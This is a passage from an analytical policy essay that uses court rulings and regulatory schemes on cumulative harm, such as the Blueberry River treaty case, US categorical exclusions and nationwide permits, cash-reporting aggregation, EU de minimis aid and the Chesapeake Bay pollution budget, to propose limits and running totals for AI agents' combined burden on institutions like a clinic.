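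The province argued that the figures exaggerated the damage, because some of the data recorded permitted activity that might never have happened and because a person can hunt in a logged clearing. Blueberry's expert had divided the land into squares five kilometres wide and found oil and gas features in 91% of those in the claim area. The province's expert used smaller squares and somewhat different boundaries and found them in 56%. Larger squares tend to produce a higher percentage because a whole square counts as disturbed even if only one pipeline crosses a corner of it.

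Burke accepted the atlas and the later dataset, partly because the province relied on the same data to manage the land. She did not treat any percentage as decisive. Moose, caribou and smaller fur-bearing animals had declined, and members described clear-cut traplines, undrinkable creeks and the smell of sour gas. Less than 14% of the area still had intact forest, compared with 60% of the province. These different kinds of evidence were consistent, which makes her conclusion more convincing than if it rested on the disputed maps alone.

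### How the permit system missed the total

The province said that its officials already considered cumulative effects when they granted permits. Burke found that neither of the two bodies involved had taken responsibility for those effects. A government ministry sold the underground rights to oil and gas, and left the protection of treaty rights largely to the Oil and Gas Commission, which permitted work on the surface. The Commission took these sales to mean that the government wanted development there. Its officials said they had no power to limit development in order to protect treaty rights from cumulative effects, and it had never refused a permit on those grounds.

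The Commission's main tool for cumulative effects was a set of indicators with warning levels. One level required attention if old forest fell below 17%. But the Commission measured this across a region so large that companies could have cut down every old tree in Blueberry's claim area without triggering the warning. Officials rated one watershed "normal" though only about 1% of it was old forest. If an indicator reached its warning level, the only consequence was more reporting.

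Blueberry's staff also had to respond to hundreds of applications a year, often without knowing how large a project would become. The Commission consulted more thoroughly on a first well site than on later expansions. When Blueberry raised cumulative effects, officials sent the same template letter, which referred it to the same indicators or to other agencies. The province was also developing a general framework for cumulative effects, but the framework set no limits on development. By the summer of 2020, officials had finished only one of its first four assessments, on grizzly bears.

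West Coast Environmental Law (2021), an advocacy group, called the province's approach fragmented, unaccountable, unenforceable and slow, and the evidence in the judgment supports this. All of these faults could occur in an agent system. A user may assume that an automatic classifier monitors the total, while its designers assume that the user has agreed to the total. An operator may average the load over a hundred clinics and miss the one that is overwhelmed, or build an alarm that only adds a line to a report.

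### The order and the agreement

Burke declared that the province had breached the treaty by permitting the cumulative impacts, and had taken up so much land that Blueberry could no longer meaningfully exercise its rights. She also declared that the province could not keep authorising activities that infringed those rights, but suspended this declaration for six months. The two sides had to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects. McCarthy Tétrault's *BC Supreme Court Rules Cumulative Effects of Industrial Development Infringe Treaty Rights* notes that existing approvals remained in force.

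The province did not appeal, so no higher court has reviewed her reasoning in this case. In January 2023 the province signed an agreement with Blueberry that limits new disturbance from oil and gas in the claim area to 750 hectares a year and provides money to restore damaged land.

Such a limit depends heavily on what counts as disturbance. A cleared strip 10 metres wide and 750 kilometres long covers 750 hectares. Adding 250 metres on each side, as the atlas does, raises the affected area to about 38,000 hectares, or 1% of the claim area. If officials count only cleared land, companies have little reason to build beside existing roads, where new work would do less additional damage. Counting the surrounding land would encourage companies to build there, but further building inside an already disturbed area would add nothing to the total.

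### Who answers for the total?

Burke accepted that other causes might have contributed, but it was enough that the province's permits, together with the lack of any enforceable way to consider cumulative effects, had meaningfully diminished Blueberry's rights. She did not have to divide the blame among oil companies, loggers and farmers, because the province had authorised the development, had known of Blueberry's concerns since at least 2012, and had the power to change the rules.

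An operator that runs all 3,000 scheduling agents is in a similar position. It wrote the rule that lets the bookings through, it can see the total, and it can change the rule. It could hardly excuse itself by showing that each booking was harmless. The argument for holding an operator responsible is much weaker if several hundred operators run the agents, because none of them authorised all the bookings. Only the clinic, which bears the harm, accepted all 12,000.

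The clinic could change its terms or refuse bookings, but the patients who found no appointment have less protection. Blueberry had a treaty right that the Canadian constitution protects, while a patient usually has no right to be seen on a particular day. Many others whom agents might burden, such as volunteers who answer questions in online forums, also have no right to enforce. Such people can show that they are worse off and still have no case like *Yahey*. The European approach to thresholds transfers better, because a public enforcer can challenge a defective rule without finding an injured person to bring the claim. But legislators would first have to pass a law that applies to operators' tiers, as the directive applies to national thresholds.

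Many agent harms, such as demands on volunteers' time, also lack a fixed territory. Blueberry's claim area had a boundary, so experts could calculate what share of it was disturbed and the court could identify who had authorised the work inside it. If agents send 10,000 poor questions to forums, the burden may be negligible when measured across the whole internet but overwhelming for the five people who run one forum. An institution with a known capacity, such as the clinic, is the closest equivalent to a territory.

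Capacity lost to agents can recover much faster than land cleared for oil wells. The province counts a strip cleared for a road or survey line as restored only after 35 years on higher ground and at least 100 years in lowland habitat. If an operator stops its agents making spare bookings tonight, the clinic has its full capacity back tomorrow, although nobody can recover the hours already lost. An operator can therefore try a limit and correct it within days, if someone is measuring the total.

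## Approving whole classes of minor actions in advance

When an operator puts a kind of minor action in its lowest tier, it gives class approval, which is advance permission for all later actions of that kind without a review of each one. American environmental law has used two forms of class approval since the 1970s. A categorical exclusion exempts a class of federal decisions from environmental assessments and impact statements. A nationwide permit allows people to fill small areas of wetland or stream if they follow its conditions. Both have traditionally required a finding that the class as a whole will do little harm, which is close to what the CJEU demanded of Ireland's thresholds.

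In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported an estimate that exclusions made up about 95% of federal reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. It also noted that many agencies did not routinely count them.

### How an agency creates an exclusion

Under the 1978 regulations, an agency could exclude only actions that "do not individually or cumulatively have a significant effect". It had to consult the Council on Environmental Quality and invite public comment, but it did not have to prepare an assessment of the exclusion itself. The evidence it gathered at this stage mattered because officials would later approve most projects in the class without detailed study.

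Some exclusions limit the size of a project, and others limit only its type. Hudson's *Recent NEPA Case Law* reports that in 2019 a federal appeals court let officials widen an interstate highway in Little Rock from six lanes to eight, and replace all the bridges on that stretch, under an exclusion for work on an existing right of way.

Each agency must also provide for "extraordinary circumstances", in which a normally harmless action may do significant damage and needs a full assessment. The Forest Service once required an assessment whenever a project site had a listed feature, such as a steep slope, a wetland or an endangered species. In 2002 it relaxed this rule, and officials now judge whether the project would affect the feature and how badly. Because they judge each project separately, they can miss a cumulative effect unless they also consider neighbouring projects.

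### Exclusions that failed in court

The Ninth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Bosworth* (2007) concerned an exclusion the Forest Service created in 2003 to reduce the risk of wildfire. It covered thinning on up to 1,000 acres and controlled burning on up to 4,500, without herbicides or new permanent roads. One project the Sierra Club challenged would have logged 984 acres and burned 4,149, just under both limits.

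The Service surveyed 2,500 earlier projects only after its deputy chief had announced that he intended to create the exclusion. He said in his request for data that the Service would use it for "supporting a categorical exclusion". The judges ruled that an agency may not collect evidence to justify a decision it has already made.

The survey also found that 74 projects had caused temporary erosion or other damage to soil and water, which the government dismissed in its report as "localized, temporary, and of minor magnitude". The Ninth Circuit answered that this was why someone had to examine the class as a whole, since the effects of several projects close together might be neither local nor minor. The Service admitted that it had not done so, but argued that it could examine each project when the time came. The judges called "relying solely on a project level analysis" inadequate.

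They also objected that the exclusion set no minimum distance between projects, "nor any cap on the number of projects in a particular watershed". In the earlier notation, the Service had limited the harm per project, t, but not the number of projects, n. It expected to treat more than 1.2 million acres a year under the exclusion. Twelve of the surveyed projects had caused significant effects, but the Service had not identified which features were responsible, so it could not keep similar projects out of the class.

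In *Oregon Wild v. United States Forest Service* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon set aside an older exclusion, CE-6, which the Service created in 1992 for work that improves timber stands or wildlife habitat. CE-6 barred herbicides and more than a mile of basic road but had no acreage limit. Officials had used it to approve commercial thinning on up to 29,000 acres in three projects in one national forest, two of them side by side.

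Judge Michael McShane ruled that the record did not show that the Service had "considered the impact of thinning at any scale". The Service had cited its experience but identified none of the projects behind it. McShane decided that the Service had no evidence for exempting thinning without limit, though he did not decide that thinning 16,000 acres would be harmful. The Service replied that it checked each project for extraordinary circumstances, but he held that an agency can't create a class with unknown effects and rely on later checks to catch the bad cases.

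CE-6 survived for 33 years partly because it had no expiry date, so nobody had to defend it again. The law gives challengers six years to sue after an agency's decision first injures them. McShane found that one of the three groups, Oregon Wild, was too late because it could have sued over a similar project in 2006. The case went ahead because the other two groups, one of which had existed only since 2020, had sued in time.

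Courts do accept exclusions backed by some evidence. McShane contrasted CE-6 with another Forest Service exclusion, which a different appeals court upheld in 2006. The Service had based that exclusion's acreage limit on findings from 154 timber harvests.

An agency can also misuse a sound exclusion. In *City of Burien v. Elwell* (2019), the Federal Aviation Administration had used one to approve a procedure for turning southbound turboprop planes west after they left Seattle-Tacoma airport. The Ninth Circuit did not object to the exclusion itself. According to Hudson's summary, it found that the agency's check for extraordinary circumstances left out the cumulative impact of foreseeable future actions, such as the airport's own development plan. The exception for unusual cases therefore has to cover other actions that affect the same people, as well as anything unusual about the action itself.

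### A definition that no longer mentions the total

In 2023 Congress added its own definition of a categorical exclusion to the National Environmental Policy Act: a category of actions that an agency has determined "normally does not significantly affect" the human environment. This definition drops the earlier phrase "individually or cumulatively", so agencies can argue that they no longer need a separate finding about the actions' combined effect. Opponents can reply that a category whose combined effect is significant does significantly affect the environment, even if the definition doesn't mention cumulative effects.

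The same law lets one agency adopt another's exclusions. This saves work, but a finding based on one agency's few hundred uses a year may not hold once a second agency adds thousands.

The CE-6 ruling doesn't settle how much the new definition matters. McShane quoted the 1978 version because the Service had created CE-6 under it. He held that agencies must still give a reasoned decision despite the deference that *Seven County* requires and the repeal of the Council's rules. But he based his ruling on the missing evidence about thinning itself, not on any failure to count separate projects. An agency with good evidence about single projects but none about their combined effects would probably be in a stronger position today than the Forest Service was in 2007.

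### How nationwide permits work

Anyone who puts dredged or fill material into waters that the Clean Water Act protects, including many wetlands, needs permission from the Army Corps of Engineers. Section 404(e) of the Act lets the Corps permit a whole category of activities if they are similar in nature, do only minimal harm when performed separately, and have only minimal cumulative effects. Unlike the new definition of an exclusion, the statute states both the separate and the cumulative test. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) contains 57 of these permits, for activities from laying oil pipelines to placing a single mooring buoy.

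Many of the permits allow the loss of up to half an acre of water or wetland. Under some, a builder can start work without telling anyone. Others require the builder to notify the local Corps office. When that requirement depends on the size of the loss, the threshold is a tenth of an acre. If the office doesn't respond to a complete notice within 45 days, the builder can usually go ahead, but silence doesn't count as approval in some cases, such as those that might affect endangered species or historic sites. An engineer who reads the notice can add conditions or require an individual permit. For some permits, the engineer can also waive a limit after finding in writing that the effects would still be minimal.

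The Corps considers cumulative effects at three levels. For each permit, headquarters estimates how often people will use it over five years, how many acres they will affect and how many acres they will have to restore in compensation. It judges these figures against the condition of waters nationwide. Regional officials then do a similar exercise for a state or district and certify that the cumulative effects there will be minimal. They can tighten but not loosen a permit's limits, and they can withdraw the permit from a watershed. Finally, the engineer who handles a notice considers the cumulative effects in the surrounding area, although the file needs only a brief statement of the conclusion.

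The regional level is probably the most useful of the three, because regional officials can respond to heavy losses in one watershed without changing the rule for everyone else.

By law, a nationwide permit lasts no more than five years, so the Corps has to justify every class again at least that often. The Forest Service never had to do this for CE-6. The current permits took effect on March 15, 2026 and expire on March 15, 2031. Builders who have started work or signed a contract when a permit expires get another year to finish.

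Renewal does not guarantee that the Corps will reconsider a permit, however. In 2026 the Corps let its permit for finfish farming lapse, but its announcement, *US Army Corps of Engineers announces publication of 2026 nationwide permits*, described no other major changes. Renewal can also loosen a permit's limits. In 2021 the Corps dropped the 300-foot limit on stream losses from ten permits but kept the half-acre limit. Some commenters on the 2026 permits wanted the half-acre limit raised to three acres, which the Corps refused. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that the Corps has since asked for more suggestions and may revise the permits before 2031. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which speaks for small businesses within the federal government, has urged the Corps to expand the permits' use.

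### What the Corps counts

Corps offices send out tens of thousands of letters a year confirming that a project qualifies for a nationwide permit. In the 2023 fiscal year, 74% of those involving dredged or fill material affected less than a tenth of an acre. If all the rest stayed within half an acre, 10,000 such projects would affect at most

7,400 × 0.1 + 2,600 × 0.5 = 2,040 acres,

compared with the 5,000 acres that a half-acre limit alone would allow. An estimate of this kind is far more informative than the limit, and the Corps can make it because it keeps a database of the letters.

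The database may omit builders who don't have to give notice, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers points out that the Act does not require it to track every use. The Corps's acreage estimates also combine temporary and permanent effects, so they don't show how much wetland is permanently lost. Commenters complained of unexplained differences between the estimates made in 2021 and those made for the 2026 renewal. The Corps listed possible reasons, including changes in the economy, better avoidance of damage and changes in data collection, but did not say how much each had contributed. Without that breakdown, readers can't tell whether the earlier predictions were wrong or conditions had changed. EPIC, an environmental policy group, asks the Corps in its *Comment Letter* to publish more about cumulative impacts in each watershed.

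The Corps's grouping rule is also controversial. It treats each separate and distant place where a pipeline or road crosses a body of water as its own project. A pipeline that destroyed 0.4 acres at each of 200 stream crossings would stay within a half-acre limit at every crossing but destroy 80 acres in total. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* objects that pipelines hundreds of miles long can be approved this way, although the Act allows only minimal harm.

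The Corps answers that harm accumulates within each body of water, and that the crossings usually affect different ones. This groups harm by affected party, which works for silt in 200 unconnected streams but less well for a bird that feeds along all of them. As a safeguard, a builder who has to give notice of one crossing must also list the others, and the engineer considers them together.

### The coal mining permit

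Nationwide Permit 21 covers surface coal mining, and for many years it had no acreage limit. In 2004 a federal judge in West Virginia ruled it unlawful because the Corps left the question of whether harm would be minimal to later reviews of individual mines. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2005, holding that the Corps could rely partly on those reviews when it predicted minimal effects. The appeals court was more generous to the agency than the courts in the two Forest Service rulings. The difference may be justified, since mining companies had to notify the Corps and an engineer could refuse permission.

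In *Kentucky Riverkeeper v. Rowlette* (2013), another appeals court rejected the 2007 version of the Corps's permit. The Corps had left the continuing effects of past mining out of its cumulative analysis. It had also relied on companies to repair or replace damaged streams without explaining why this would keep the total harm minimal. The Corps had replaced that version by the time of the ruling, and the current version has a half-acre limit.

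### Is class approval worth the risk?

The best argument for class approval is that experts have limited time. In 2024 the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notice under a nationwide permit and 253 days for a standard individual permit. If every mooring buoy needed an individual permit, Corps staff would have less time for large developments. The shorter wait also gives builders a reason to keep projects small enough to qualify. The Corps cites the 74% figure as evidence that they do, although many of those projects might have been small anyway.

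Refusing to approve a class of actions can also do harm. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld reluctantly agreed with the *Bosworth* ruling. He thought it common sense that clearing brush would reduce the damage from forest fires, and noted that the exclusion covered less than half of one percent of federal land. But he found nothing in the government's evidence to support his view, so he voted against the exclusion.

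These cases don't show that most class approvals are unsound. Four of the 21 environmental rulings from federal appeals courts that Hudson reviewed for 2019 involved exclusions, and the agencies won three of them. Challengers also choose which exclusions to contest, so those that reach court are probably weaker than average. In each failure, the agency had little evidence about the total, and no routine check had exposed this before someone sued. That is a good reason to require better evidence and a regular count, but it would be hard to justify reviewing every mooring buoy individually.

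The balance is similar for agents, since people soon stop reading routine approval requests. But an operator can count uses much more easily than the Corps can, because software can log every use without anyone filling in a form.

### What a class approval for agents should state

An approval should define the class narrowly enough to exclude actions already known to cause trouble. "Any booking the agent can cancel" is too broad for the invented clinic because it includes late cancellations. If a trial turns up harmful cases, the operator should find out what they have in common and exclude actions that share it. The Forest Service failed to do this with its twelve projects.

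The approval also needs a limit on each action and a limit on the total that falls on any one affected party over a stated period. *Bosworth* shows the problem with having only the first. Before deciding, the operator should gather evidence that the number of uses it expects would be harmless. It should record both the number and the evidence. If agents exceed that number, the finding of harmlessness no longer covers their actions, even if each one still fits the approved description.

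The Seattle case shows that exceptions should depend on the state of the affected party, such as how full the clinic is, as well as on the action. An operator should also decide in advance whether a request counts as approved if nobody responds. Automatic approval after a delay may be reasonable for a minor action that someone can fully undo, but the Corps withholds it where a mistake could destroy something irreplaceable.

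Every use should be logged, including those that need no notice, and someone should be able to suspend the approval for one affected party without suspending it everywhere. The approval should also expire. Five years is far too long for agents, since those in the clinic example would make about 22 million spare bookings in that time. An operator could set the expiry at a number of uses or a date, whichever comes first, and end the approval early if it changes the underlying model. To renew the approval, the operator should have to compare the total it predicted with the actual total and explain the difference. The operator should also specify what happens to tasks in progress when the approval ends, as the Corps does with its extra year.

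Suppose one operator runs all 3,000 scheduling agents and agrees with the clinic that they may waste at most 1% of its capacity, which is 64 hours or 256 late cancellations a day. Each agent could then cancel late about once every 12 days, instead of four times a day. The approval might run for 30 days, cover only bookings at that clinic, and stop on any day when the clinic reports that it is nearly full. The last condition matters even more if other operators' agents use the clinic, because their bookings also reduce its remaining capacity.

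## Laws that keep a running total against a limit

A limit like the invented clinic's 64 hours a day works only if someone adds up the cancelled bookings as they happen and stops the agents when the hours run out. This requires a running total, a record of accumulated effect updated with each action. Governments have kept running totals of cash payments, subsidies, water pollution and damaged land. In each case they had to decide what to count, whose actions to add together, and what should happen at the limit.

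### Cash deposits in the United States

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The Treasury set that figure in 1972. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, explains that in 1987 the Treasury also required banks to add up related transactions, because people were splitting large sums to avoid the reports.

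eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if they total more than $10,000 in a business day and the bank knows they are by or on behalf of the same person. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately. It combines transactions from all its domestic branches and counts weekend deposits towards the next business day.

The phrase "by or on behalf of" means that deposits are grouped both by who makes them and by whom they are made for. If two employees each deposit $6,000 for the same shop, the shop's total is $12,000 and the bank must file a report. The bank must also file one if a courier deposits $6,000 for each of two unrelated shops, because the courier has handled $12,000.

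The bank has to add up only the transactions it knows to be linked. In *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a 2003 FinCEN ruling, a customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two outlets of a money-transfer company on the same day. Neither outlet knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so FinCEN ruled that the company had to file the report.

That ruling sensibly puts the duty on whoever can see the total, but because the duty depends on what the bank knows, it also gives a bank a reason not to look. GAO found that some banks recorded who brought in the cash for every transaction, others did so only from amounts such as $500, and three large banks recorded nothing about that person below $10,000. A bank in the last group would probably never connect the courier's two deposits. The rule for casinos is a little stricter. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a casino is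 treated as knowing what any employee learns on the job, including from its books and logs. For AI agents, it would be better to hold operators responsible for whatever their logs would reveal if someone checked.

Nobody adds up one person's cash deposits across different banks, so someone can deposit $9,000 at each of five banks, $45,000 in all, without triggering a cash report. Banks may share information about suspected money laundering, and FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists more than 7,200 institutions registered to do so. But only about 65,000 of that year's 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity, or 1.4%, mentioned such sharing.

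Congress closed some of these gaps by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The offence, called structuring, covers deposits spread over several days or banks, which the daily count misses. According to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, the government must prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks report large ones, and intended to prevent a report. The money can be legal. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* lists the penalty as up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Because a conviction can lead to prison, intent matters here in a way that it did not in the Tennessee Gas case.

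When a customer's cash deposits exceed the $10,000 limit, the bank still completes the transaction but files a report. In fiscal 2025 banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million of these reports. GAO estimated that 96% of law enforcement agencies with direct access had used cash reports in the previous three years, but found that, through FinCEN's portal, agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also use copies in their own systems, and investigators can read some details in the search results without opening a report, but most reports still seem to go unread.

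The tax agency's investigators value cash reports more than that figure suggests. The IRS (2026) reports that 66.8% of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with at least one cash report. In 89.1% of those, at least one report combined several transactions. This suggests that adding up small deposits produces many records that investigators later find. It doesn't show that the records exposed the crimes, because people who handle a lot of cash will often have such reports whether or not they are guilty. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with any report under the bank secrecy law, and 9.2% of those, or about 1% of all the investigations, began with a cash report.

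### Small subsidies in the European Union

EU countries must normally notify the European Commission before subsidising a business, but they may give small amounts, called de minimis aid, without doing so. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/2831* (2023) lets a company receive up to €300,000 of this aid from each country over any three years. Before each new grant, officials add up the de minimis aid the company received in the previous three years. A company therefore can't take €300,000 in December and another €300,000 in January, as it could if the count restarted each year.

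Officials convert loans, guarantees and tax breaks into the value of an equivalent grant. If they don't yet know the amount of a capped benefit, they must assume it will reach the cap. Article 3 of the regulation, as printed by the publisher Boom, counts aid from the moment the company gains a legal right to it, regardless of when the money arrives. Both rules would suit agents. For example, the clinic could count each spare booking as 15 lost minutes when it accepts the booking, and subtract them if someone else fills the slot.

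Companies under common control in one country count as a single company, so an owner can't get a larger allowance by setting up subsidiaries there. But the limit applies separately in each country, so a business that operates in all 27 EU countries could in principle receive €8.1 million (27 × €300,000).

The limit is meant to protect competition, but officials total the aid for each recipient separately. If 1,000 firms in one industry each received the maximum, they would have €300 million of public money between them without any firm exceeding its limit, and a rival with no subsidy would have to compete against them. The Commission excludes basic farming and fishing from the regulation because smaller sums could distort competition there. Separate rules for farming limit each country's total as well as the amount each farm can receive.

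For years the system relied largely on companies' own reports, according to *New EU De-minimis Registration Obligation* by the law firm Altius. Another law firm, Dittmar, says that Finnish municipalities had no access to the state's register of business subsidies, and that neither Finland nor the Commission knew in full how much small aid Finnish authorities had granted. Since January 2026, authorities across the EU have had to record each grant in a central register within 20 working days and check the company's total before granting more.

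The register started out empty, so companies still have to declare their earlier aid. According to Wallonie Entreprendre (2026), a Belgian regional agency, a company currently declares the aid it received over the last three years, and the authority checks the total before making and recording the grant. The declarations can stop once the register holds three years of data.

The delay in recording grants could let a company exceed the limit. It could ask two cities for €200,000 each in the same week, and both might find nothing in the register and approve. The company would then have €400,000 before either entry appeared. An honest declaration might prevent this, but only if it mentions pending applications. Agents could take millions of actions in 20 days, so a shared record would have to reserve part of the allowance before each action goes ahead.

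A country that wants to give a company more than €300,000 can still notify the Commission or use another exemption. The limit therefore separates automatic approval from closer review, much like the top of an operator's lowest tier. No one knows how well the limit has worked, because nobody collected complete figures before 2026 and the register is less than a year old.

### Pollution in the Chesapeake Bay

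The Chesapeake Bay receives water from six states and Washington, D.C. Nitrogen and phosphorus from sewage, farms, streets and the air feed algae, and when the algae decay they use up oxygen that fish and crabs need. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated how much pollution the bay could take and still meet water quality standards. It set yearly limits of about 186 million pounds of nitrogen, 12.5 million pounds of phosphorus and 6.45 billion pounds of sediment, and divided them among the states and river basins. The states divided their shares among sewage plants, farms and other sources, and agreed to have all the necessary measures in place by 2025.

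They missed that deadline for nitrogen and phosphorus. According to the programme's computer model, the measures in place by 2023 were enough to achieve about 57% of the required cut in nitrogen, 67% of the cut in phosphorus and all of the cut in sediment. In December 2025 the states and the EPA adopted a revised agreement covering the years to 2040.

Sewage plants did much better than farms, together meeting their 2025 targets about a decade early. A plant discharges through a pipe, where staff can measure the nitrogen, and it needs a permit that regulators can tighten. Rain washes fertiliser and manure off thousands of fields, and most farms need no discharge permit. States mainly pay farmers to plant winter crops or put trees beside streams, then use the model to estimate how much pollution this prevents. If a strip of trees catches less nitrogen than estimated, the official total falls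 by more than the actual pollution.

Even a careful budget can turn out to be wrong if the system it covers changes. The Conowingo Dam on the Susquehanna River used to trap a large share of the sediment and nutrients flowing towards Chesapeake Bay, and regulators set the bay's pollution budget on the assumption that it would continue to. The reservoir filled with sediment sooner than expected, so the states had to cut nitrogen by about another 6 million pounds a year, even though no farm or city had increased its own pollution.

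When a state falls behind, the EPA can object to its permits, require permits for more sources or redirect grants, but it can't order every Pennsylvania farmer to plant trees. Several downstream states sued the agency in 2020, arguing that it had been too lenient with Pennsylvania, and settled in 2023.

### Disturbed land in sage-grouse habitat

The greater sage-grouse is a bird of the American West that tends to avoid wells, busy roads and tall structures. In 2015 the Bureau of Land Management and the Forest Service adopted plans that limited such development to 3% of the bird's best habitat in most states and 5% in Wyoming. Later administrations have revised the plans, but the original design shows how much a limit depends on what officials count toward it.

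Wyoming's 5% limit counted land burned by wildfire as disturbed, while the 3% limit covered only human structures and works. After a bad fire season, the 5% limit could therefore be stricter than the 3% limit. How strict either limit is also depends on whether officials count only the cleared ground or also the surrounding land that animals avoid. The same is true of the disturbance limit that followed the *Yahey* ruling.

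The choice of area matters as much. In a habitat unit of 200,000 acres, a 3% limit allows 6,000 acres of development, and companies could put all of it around one breeding ground. The plans therefore also applied the 3% test to the area around each proposed project. If that area is 10,000 acres, the limit there is 300 acres.

The biggest weakness was the exemptions. Officials counted development on private land, but could refuse permission only for federal land. They also had to respect existing oil and gas leases and mining rights under an 1872 law. Once a habitat unit reached 3%, the Bureau would refuse most new projects, but companies with older rights could still build. The total could therefore exceed the limit even if every official followed the plan.

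### Which limits held?

The four systems differ most in how they group actions and in what happens when the total reaches the limit.

| | Cash reports | EU small subsidies | Chesapeake Bay | Sage-grouse habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Dollars in cash | Euros of grant value | Pounds of pollutant, partly modelled | Acres of disturbed land |
| Counted together | One person's known transactions at one bank in a day | Aid to one company group in one country over three years | All sources in the bay's watershed over a year | All counted development in a habitat unit, and around each project |
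| Limit | $10,000 | €300,000 | About 186 million pounds for nitrogen | 3%, or 5% in Wyoming |
| Who keeps the record | Each bank | A central register since 2026 | The EPA and the states | Land agencies |
| At the limit | The bank reports and completes the transaction | The exemption ends | The EPA puts pressure on the states | Officials refuse new projects, with exemptions |

The Chesapeake programme offers the clearest comparison, because its sewage plants and farms shared the same bay, deadline and overall pollution limit. The plants had measured discharges and a regulator that could refuse or tighten a permit. Most farms had neither, and the programme fell furthest short on farm pollution. Money also played a part, since a city can raise sewage charges to pay for better equipment, while a farmer can't easily raise the price of corn. The comparison still suggests that measurement and the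 power to refuse permits matter a great deal.

Counting a total without the power to refuse additions to it produces a good record but little protection. Banks can count cash almost perfectly, but the $10,000 rule never stops a deposit, because its purpose is to help investigators. An agent system that copied the rule would record how many hours a clinic had lost but would not prevent the loss. The sage-grouse plans gave officials the power to refuse, but only over some of those who could add to the total.

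Without a single record of aid, several authorities in Finland could each follow the rules while nobody could check the total. The EU register should make that check possible, but there is no evidence yet that it has reduced excess aid.

A rule against splitting is essential only when officials count each actor's total separately. A person can stay under each bank's daily limit by using five banks, and an owner could get round the subsidy limit with five companies if the EU didn't treat them as one. But a factory that divides its waste between two pipes still adds the same number of pounds to the bay. Similarly, if the clinic counts all wasted hours, operators gain nothing by spreading bookings over more agents. If it instead gives each operator a share of the 64 hours, one operator could gain by registering as ten, and the clinic would need something like the EU's rule on common control.

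These cases suggest that a limit holds best when people can measure what it covers, one record shows the whole total, someone can refuse the next action, and splitting an action into smaller ones brings no advantage. Only the sewage plants came close to meeting all four conditions and had measured success. That is thin evidence for a general rule, though there are also independent reasons for each condition.

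### Privacy, cost and fairness

A record of everyone's small actions can be intrusive. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that American institutions filed more than 28.7 million financial reports in fiscal 2025, mostly because customers had used a lot of cash, not because anyone suspected a serious crime. It also infers that the system doesn't work well from the low share of investigations that begin with a report. That share leaves out reports that help with investigations already under way, but the privacy objection doesn't depend on how often reports start investigations.

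Record-keepers can collect less personal information. GAO estimated that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used the information on customers' gender, which banks had included in 77% of reports. Counting by affected party can be even less intrusive. A clinic needs to know how many late cancellations it received, and perhaps which operators' agents made them, but it can count them without patients' names. Adding up one person's actions across many institutions, as a complete count of cash would, requires far more personal information. The hospitals with separate privacy budgets faced the same problem.

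Keeping a running total also costs money. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports a letter in which members of Congress put the yearly cost of complying with the bank secrecy law at $59 billion, though cash reports are only one part of that law. Banks told GAO that the aggregation rule had raised their staff and technology costs. Most of the difficulty lay in identifying who was behind each transaction, not in adding the amounts. Agent logs can record the operator automatically, so the equivalent cost should be lower if operators identify themselves honestly.

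Part of the cost of cash reports comes from a limit that has not changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and an adjusted limit would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the limit to $30,000 and adjust it every five years. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was also considering higher limits and might take account of how long a bank has known its customer.

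Investigators would lose some useful records if the limit were higher. The IRS found that nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a cash report of less than $20,000, though some of those people may have had larger reports as well. But in GAO's survey, an estimated 90% of agencies said they could have used reports of suspicious activity instead, 64% with similar efficiency and 26% with less. A moderate increase with regular adjustment seems reasonable. Exemptions for well-known customers have helped less than expected, because large banks often found it easier to file a report than to document an exemption. An operator's own exemptions should take less work than the check they replace.

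The most serious objection is that a count can make innocent behaviour look guilty. TIGTA reviewed a random sample of cases from 2012 to 2014 in which the tax agency had seized money for structuring. The money came from a legal source in 252 of the 278 cases where the auditors could determine its source. Apart from the structuring, the only illegal activity they found in those 252 cases was tax violations in 21 of them. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. The government kept $17.1 million in the 231 cases without tax violations.

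Investigators usually seized the money based on the deposit pattern and interviewed the owner afterwards. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that the investigators had considered it. Some owners with legal money may still have split deposits to avoid reports, which is an offence. But the programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and it mostly caught other people. The tax agency stopped most such seizures in October 2014, and in 2016 it began writing to owners about getting their money back.

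This is a good argument for separating the count from the penalty. When a total looks suspicious, someone should ask for an explanation before imposing a penalty. Pausing an agent's bookings for an hour does its user little harm, and the operator can restore them if the pattern turns out to be innocent. Suspending the user's account for fraud should require more evidence than the total alone.

Limits can also seem unfair to latecomers. If existing wells already occupy 3% of a habitat unit, the next company can't drill, even though its well would do no more damage than the earlier ones. A patient would likewise be turned away if their agent contacted the clinic after other people's agents had used up the day's allowance. A strict limit has to turn someone away, but it doesn't always have to favor whoever comes first. The EU counts only grants from a three-year window, so a company regains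 allowance as its old grants drop out of the count. Virginia lets sewage plants trade nitrogen allowances, so a growing town can pay another town to pollute less. The clinic could also reserve part of its daily allowance for the afternoon, or let patients with urgent needs go first.
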